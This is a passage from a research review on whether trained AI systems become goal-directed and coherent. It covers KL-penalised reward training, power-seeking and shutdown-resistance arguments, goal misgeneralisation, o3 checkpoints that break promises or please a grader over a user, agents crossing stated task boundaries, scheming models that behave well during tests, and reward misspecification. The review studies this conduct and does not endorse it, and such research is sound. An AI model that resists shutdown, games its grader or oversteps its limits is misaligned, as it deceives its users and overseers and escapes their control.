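Here $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, first define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can then be rewritten as

$$\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta\, D[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

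The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative. The best policy reduces the divergence to zero, so it is $\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Fan applies it to rewards based on human preferences and to rewards from automatic checks of an answer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends it to an agent's whole sequence of steps. That version is only approximate when chance affects the outcome, because the formula also makes lucky events more likely, and no policy can change the odds of those events.

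Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and only the second earns a reward of 1. Training multiplies the odds of the second answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| Base model, no reward | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |

As $\beta$ tends to zero, the probability of the rewarded answer tends to 1, much as lowering $\lambda$ in the urn task brought a reasoner's belief closer to the Bayesian answer. But developers choose $\beta$, whereas $\lambda$ represented the difficulty of updating, which could fall as computation became cheaper. Even with unlimited capacity, data and computation, a model trained at $\beta = 0.2$ would give the rewarded answer 94% of the time. To forecast 100%, we would have to predict that its developers will lower $\beta$.

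Training time can have a similar effect, however. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments that compared using an explicit penalty with stopping training once the policy had moved a given distance from the base model. The penalty let the policy earn more of the measured reward at that distance, but no more of the reward the researchers cared about. Without a penalty, the length of training helps determine how far the policy moves, so longer training can bring it closer to the pure reward maximiser.

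The base model also affects which high-scoring behaviour appears. Suppose the only strategy that earns a reward of 1 is a strange one that the base model would try once in a billion attempts. At $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal policy would use it about once in 7 million attempts. At $\beta = 0.04$, it would use it 99% of the time. A modest change in the training recipe could therefore matter more than a large change in model size.

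With no penalty, many policies can be ideal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example, the base model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong outputs 0.25 each. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy drops the wrong outputs but keeps the proportions among the correct ones, so their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. If $\beta$ is exactly zero, a policy that always produces the first output is equally good.

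A real network may not be able to match those proportions exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the proportions, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third output in 88% of its answers. The more varied policy scores better on the objective until $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, when the repetitive one overtakes it. A limited network can therefore become repetitive as $\beta$ falls even though the ideal stays varied. Dymetman thinks this helps explain why reward training often improves a model's first attempt at a problem but sometimes leaves it solving fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts.

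### Why capable systems might pursue goals

Some researchers expect capable systems to seek resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of their objective. Steve Omohundro gave an early argument for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He assumes that an AI system has goals, acts in the world to achieve them, and can work out the consequences of changing itself. He concludes that such a system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from alteration, stay in operation and acquire resources, unless something counteracts these tendencies.

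Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, set out in *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns the means that many goals share. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes would both achieve more with extra computers, and both would achieve little if someone switched them off. Bostrom can therefore predict that a system will seek these means without knowing its final goal, as long as the means would serve that goal and the system understands its situation well enough to see this. Seeking the extra resources must also be worth the risk, which it might not be if people would notice and intervene.

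Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, that would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

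The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and gives enough weight to later rewards. They also assume that staying on keeps more outcomes available, and that the possible reward functions, taken together, don't favor some of those outcomes over others. The conclusion then follows largely from counting the outcomes each choice leaves available.

Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes less in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He imagines someone in Berkeley who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a city they prefer. After three rides, they are back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. Yudkowsky argues more generally that this kind of needless loss can result from choices that don't fit any consistent set of probabilities and utilities.

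His second premise is that strong, general optimisation will remove such losses when they are easy to find and avoid. The optimisation might come from training, programmers, or the system itself. He accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation. He concludes only that people won't be able to predict any large, specific inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised system, because the system could also find and correct any inconsistency that people can find in advance.

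This is a version of the forecast about relaxing limits, with stated exceptions. Arbital allows that some inconsistencies might be harmless and so not worth fixing, and that a system might become powerful through sheer computing power without much general optimisation. It also allows that something better than probability theory and expected utility might exist but be undiscovered.

### Coherence without a goal

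Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply a goal in the ordinary sense. Take a robot that only twitches. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever action the robot takes after each history of events, and 0 to every other action:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot maximises this function perfectly, and so would any other system with a function built the same way. Even the traveller could be coherent, if she enjoys going round in taxis. Her trip looks like a waste only because we assume she cares about money and where she ends up. We therefore can't tell whether a system will seek resources just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

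*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this objection technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training is one way to connect them. Developers mostly reward results, such as a program that works or a customer who buys something, so training would discourage an agent from spending resources only to end up where it started. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace describes three ways coherence could matter in practice. An agent has reasons to repair its own inconsistent preferences, its makers have reasons to repair them too, and coherent agents may have an advantage over others.

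AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there will be some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness in systems that already have a little of it. This seems right. Shah's objection shows that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directedness, but developers have strong reasons to train systems that achieve results. The argument also needs the premise that the system has preferences about outcomes, and that comes from the training objective. For a pure predictor, pressure towards coherence would improve its probabilities without giving it a goal. None of these arguments gives the rate at which real models become coherent as they grow, so that has to be measured.

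In 2023 Elliott Thornley raised a different objection, about what the theorems prove. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't show that breaking an axiom causes losses. Showing that requires a further argument, like the one about taxis, and such arguments have their own premises.

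Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo might be unable to choose because the two lives would be so different. If she were exactly indifferent, a €100 bonus for taking the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, her preferences are incomplete.

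This seems to expose her to losses. She could swap the Lisbon offer that includes a €100 bonus for the Oslo offer, then swap Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up €100 worse off. Thornley answers that she can avoid the loss without completing her preferences if she never chooses an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule forbids the second swap, so she keeps the Oslo offer.

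One reply is that, after enough choices, an agent with this rule may behave much like one with complete preferences. This is plausible if the agent has already turned down most of the options it will meet again, but less so in new situations. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design useful agents that don't resist shutdown. If that works, agents can become more capable without all taking the form that the coherence arguments predict.

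### From the best policy to the trained network

Another difficulty is that training may not find the optimal policy. Alex Turner, who had led the work on optimal policies and power, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people were confusing what the training algorithm favours with what the trained network tries to achieve. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights $\theta$ by

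$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the output $y$ more likely. The reward only determines how far to move in that direction, and the network need not represent the reward or know that it exists.

In Turner's example, a robot puts rubbish in a bin and a person then presses a button to reward it. A perfect reward maximiser would take control of the button. But if the robot never pressed the button during training, no update ever made pressing it more likely. The updates strengthened whatever computations led the robot to put rubbish in the bin. Training would also almost certainly miss the strange strategy that the base model would try once in a billion attempts. If the policy stays close to the base model, a run of a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of including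 that strategy even once, however often the ideal policy would use it.

Training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as a tidy room. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

This argument applies better to some training methods than to others. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A system that predicts the reward of possible plans and chooses the best one aims at reward by design. Turner's essay mainly concerned methods that don't plan this way.

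Language models raise a further problem for the argument, which Turner has since acknowledged. The robot in the example starts training without any concept of reward, but a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already produce thoughts about what a grader wants, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. In 2025 Turner considered reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that valued the reward signal above completing its tasks.

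The argument about power does not need optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with the weaker condition that changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If the agent with one outcome after shutdown and three if it stays on always chooses the second-best outcome, it is never optimal, but it still avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. This is because, for each set of rewards that leads it to accept shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any other outcome leads it to stay on.

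This makes the argument much more relevant to real systems, which are rarely optimal but can be trained for many purposes. The argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot, whose behaviour doesn't depend on how it ranks outcomes. It also doesn't give the probability that a particular model will resist shutdown, because developers don't choose training settings at random. If they can reliably train a model to accept shutdown, it doesn't matter how many other settings would have made it resist.

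### Different goals with the same reward

Even a network that earns every available reward may have learned a goal that its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end.

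The agent kept its ability to avoid obstacles and monsters in the new levels. Any policy needed those skills to earn nearly full reward in training. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either goal. A high reward is therefore much better evidence of what an agent can do than of what it is trying to do. This can be dangerous because an agent may competently pursue the wrong goal.

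A larger network wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because extra capacity doesn't add information about which goal the developers intended. More varied training can add that information, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels helped. But the pressure to learn the right goal may be weak. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only one level out of 500, an agent that always runs to that end still earns at least 99.8% of the reward.

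For language models, the unintended goal might be to do what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that such a model behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Among other possibilities, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that pursues only the rewards that follow its current action from one that tries to get developers to select it for deployment. The second might give up reward to improve its chances of selection.

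Højmark and colleagues separated the first two goals by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a model told in its prompt what the grader rewards may recognise a test and answer accordingly. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

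The documents had to give the two authorities conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one authority's preference, and models guessed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders would want to comply, and adopted the style. Once the preferences conflicted, the researchers correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks.

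They then applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model could complete its work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
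| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main effect came from documents saying the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoint could evidently keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

The average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 other coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. Little changed when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

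These results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't give the rate for models that people use. They also don't refute Turner's prediction. Højmark and colleagues count any behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, including pleasing the grader to serve some other goal, whereas Turner means a system that would choose reward over completing the task. One late checkpoint came closer to that. A user asked it for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and it satisfied the grader instead of the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so we can't tell how common such behaviour was.

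But the results do undermine the hope that more training will reveal and correct every unintended goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin lowers the reward for running to the right, but no training example can lower the reward of a model that correctly anticipates its grader, because the grader determines the reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that more varied training may even favour the goal of satisfying the grader, since working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task.

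## Measured goal-directedness and coherence as models grow

A model that always tries to satisfy its grader keeps making the same kind of mistake. Models also fail inconsistently, for example by fixing a bug on one attempt and deleting the wrong file on the next. It matters which kind remains as models improve, because mistakes that all push towards the same outcome can amount to pursuing a goal, while random ones are more like accidents.

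Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that smarter systems would pursue goals more consistently, since humans are apparently the smartest animals and constantly undermine their own plans. To test this "hot mess theory", Sohl-Dickstein had four volunteers compile a list of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single set of goals explains what an entity does. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

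The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so it isn't clear what the coherence ranking measured. A thermostat may seem coherent just because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that an entity could become more effective while becoming less coherent. Suppose effectiveness is raw capability multiplied by the share of it that serves the entity's goals. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40.

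### Consistent and inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They had models attempt the same question many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other:

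$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors before dividing.

Suppose a canteen needs 100 meals a day, and its manager repeatedly asks a model how many to order:

| Model | Average order | Standard deviation | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
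|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 10 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Large | 97 | 6 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 80% |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

The large model's orders are closer to the target on average and vary less. Its error-incoherence is still four times as high, because bias has fallen further than variance. The broken model, which always orders nothing, has zero error-incoherence. The measure describes the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, so it can rise even as the model gets closer to the ideal.

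On coding tasks, a model's error-incoherence on a single test equals its pass rate. Hägele and colleagues ran each task 30 times and recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the error is their sum, $1-p$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$. If a model improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence on that test therefore also rises from 10% to 90%. High error-incoherence on these tasks means that the model's failures mostly occur on tests it often passes.

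### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they also asked the commercial models for a probability for each answer, so that a model could divide probability among several answers instead of having to pick one.

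Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, for software repairs, with the number of actions. Among the Qwen3 models on GPQA, this relationship was almost identical at every size, although the larger models got more answers right.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

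Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, raising accuracy and slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The two findings are compatible. A larger budget gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, whereas an attempt may run unusually long within a given budget because the model is struggling. If so, long reasoning is more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause, and extra inference compute needn't make models less coherent.

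Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With groups of size $E$, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias stayed the same. If the canteen manager averaged nine of the large model's orders, the variance would fall from 36 to 4, the error from 45 to 13, and error-incoherence from 80% to 31%. Agents often can't use this method because they can't average an action they have already taken, such as sending an email, with other attempts.

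The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

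The rise on the hardest questions was noisy. When the researchers repeated the MMLU test with two other model families, the rise appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. Total error fell more reliably with size, as the weak form of the forecast predicts. The strong form requires a model to give the ideal answer in each case, and on hard questions the variation between attempts seems to disappear more slowly than the rest of the error.

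### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues asked whether a network first learns what to aim for or how to get there. They trained transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and the transformers learned to predict each step from the current position.

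The networks ranged from 47,000 to 5 million parameters. In the test, each started from 4,096 points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks stayed on course for longer. The bias and variance of their final positions both fell with network size, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

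The design makes this conclusion less secure, because low bias in this test is weak evidence that a network has the right goal. Each network always chose the most likely next digit, so it took the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance here is the spread of final positions across starting points, whereas in the other experiments it was the spread across repeated attempts. If the starting points surround the minimum evenly, a network that never moved would have almost no bias and a large variance, even though it had learned no objective.

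### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong writer RobertM argues that the paper's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent is misleading, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since both the survey and the imitation of an optimiser showed a clear rise. For language models, RobertM's reading seems closer to the data.

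RobertM also objects to the measure because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong. RobertM isn't reassured by this that such a model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to ours. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because the model's errors would differ from one attempt to the next. That is true of the tasks in the test, but we still don't know what the model would do elsewhere, because two models can agree on every familiar input and differ completely on new ones.

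The hardest case is a model that behaves well during tests so that it can pursue another goal later. RobertM complained that the paper excludes such models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, which counts as bias. But the bias would appear only once the model acted on its hidden goal. Until then, its answers would match the target, and any remaining errors could look random.

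Bias can also come from ignorance. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time, even though the error serves no goal of theirs. A fall in bias as models grow may therefore mean that they know more, and isn't necessarily evidence about their goals.

Another critic questioned the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer, while long arguments can support several. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more for any model, so the pattern could come from the questions. This leaves the correlation intact but weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models less consistent.

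Others pointed out that developers are working hard to build agents that finish long tasks, which requires consistency. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces the total error but isn't particularly aimed at changing what share of it is random. That may be right, but the total matters more for judging how effective a future agent will be. The canteen's large model does its job far better than the small one, whatever share of its remaining error is random.

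After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and revised their public summary. They now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model size as inconsistent, and treat the link with longer reasoning as the most robust finding. They also make a fairer claim, presenting the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

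### Capability that models leave unused

An agent can also fall short of a goal because it doesn't use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. If random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, and the model can build one of 17.5 cm but builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.8. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its limited capabilities.

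To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of the same size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

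The second task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes changed its actions at random or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands with noisy measurements. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, and 30 runs of each.

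Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. With one measurement each, an 8 cm block will seem taller than an 8.5 cm block about 33% of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each block reduces this to 4%.

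The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves, so long conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but the model still did worse than its skills allowed.

An optimality account could explain the missing measurements as the best response to a hidden penalty. The task didn't penalize measuring, but Everitt and colleagues note that developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. The models may have been making a sensible trade-off given that training. A theorist can add this kind of explanation after the fact, so it would need a test, such as training two copies of a model with different penalties for length.

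More skilled models were not reliably more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower specified for them, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The two most goal-directed models were among the newest, which may be a sign of progress. However, the researchers excluded models trained to reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's responses.

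Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on practical tasks. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, they used capability benchmarks to predict how fifteen model services would carry out the steps of τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Models with similar benchmark results sometimes differed substantially in execution. These differences were consistent across subsets of the tasks, so they seem to be stable traits of the models.

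Even simple signs of goal-directedness vary between models from different developers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with plans that mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it already held many territories, so being ahead could explain some of the difference.

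Users don't always want an agent to use every capability it has. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 web tasks with and without a stated boundary on what they were allowed to do. The agents' raw success rates ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%. When there was a boundary, they crossed it in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model. More capable agents weren't reliably better or worse at respecting the boundary, so we can't use a forecast of how well a future model will do a task to predict whether it will stop where its user wants.

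### Wrong beliefs or weak goals

Some failures that look like a lack of goal-directedness may come from mistaken beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could find its way to a goal square on a grid, with the whole grid shown as text in the prompt. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference.

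The model handled intermediate goals well. In every run where it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. We might expect this from a predictor that gives some weight to familiar patterns even when the prompt makes them irrelevant.

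They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal vectors. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. They used this reconstruction as an estimate of what the model believed. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. A larger model with a more accurate internal map might therefore look more goal-directed even if it pursues goals in the same way.

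Some of that 58% could be coincidence. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. The figure was highest on fairly open grids, at 88%, and lowest in mazes, at 37%. Changing the model's internal vectors one layer at a time also didn't change its moves, so Arghal and colleagues haven't shown that the map they decoded guides the model's behaviour.

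### Preferences that fit together

The clearest evidence that models become more coherent as they grow comes from their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked whether the models' preferences formed cycles, like those of the traveller who kept paying for taxis between three cities.

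A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also had stronger preferences, and a utility function described their choices better. In this function, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

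where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

This looks like what the coherence arguments predict, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This sensibly removes a preference for whichever option comes first, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" appear indifferent between all outcomes. Preferences may therefore appear to strengthen with size partly because larger models answer by position less often.

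A good predictor of human writing would also learn a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes, because people broadly agree that some things are better than others. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models' values go beyond repeating biases in the training data, but the absence of preference cycles isn't enough to show this. A model can also rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

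*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a more recent study, tries to connect preferences with actions. It uses a model's choices between pairs to place goals on a scale of importance and harms on a scale of severity. The scales match the direction of 99% of the choices between goals and 98% of those between harms. The hypothesis is that the two scales together can predict when a model will do harm to protect its assigned goal, with more important goals making harm more likely. If that works, orderly preferences will help forecast a model's behaviour as well as describe its answers.

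These findings are compatible with the noisy rise in error-incoherence on hard questions. Choosing between two short descriptions is easy, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy tasks. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be erratic while carrying out a long plan to achieve one.

### When the reward is wrong

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined targets, such as correct answers and working code. They acknowledge that a badly specified objective would change the analysis. Bias would then include both the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. More capable models should reduce the first gap, along with the variance. There is no reason to expect them to reduce the second, which could come to dominate the error.

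Suppose the canteen's developers reward a model for never running out of food and forget to penalise waste, so that the ideal order under their reward is 150 meals. A very capable model might order 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The canteen needs 100 meals, so the squared bias is 2,500 and the variance is 4. Error-incoherence is below 0.2%, and greater capability won't bring the order back to 100.

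Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already found this in small reinforcement-learning agents. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. For each task they also defined the true reward, which the agents never received. They varied the agents' number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

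In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped the joining cars on the slip road. For illustration, suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, and one more car merging would slow them to 27. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27 if the car merges and 28.6 if it never moves. The larger networks did better on the reward they were given, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

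True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. More training or finer control could also lower it. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. With the other four flawed rewards, larger networks caused no such fall. When Pan and colleagues rewarded an Atari plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and scored more points. A flawed reward can therefore be harmless if the best way to earn it also serves the real purpose.

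In four of the five harmful cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Below that size, the flawed reward and the true one could rise together, so it was hard to predict from smaller agents what larger ones would do. To anticipate the change, someone would have had to work out the best policy for the flawed reward and notice that it left cars waiting on the slip road.
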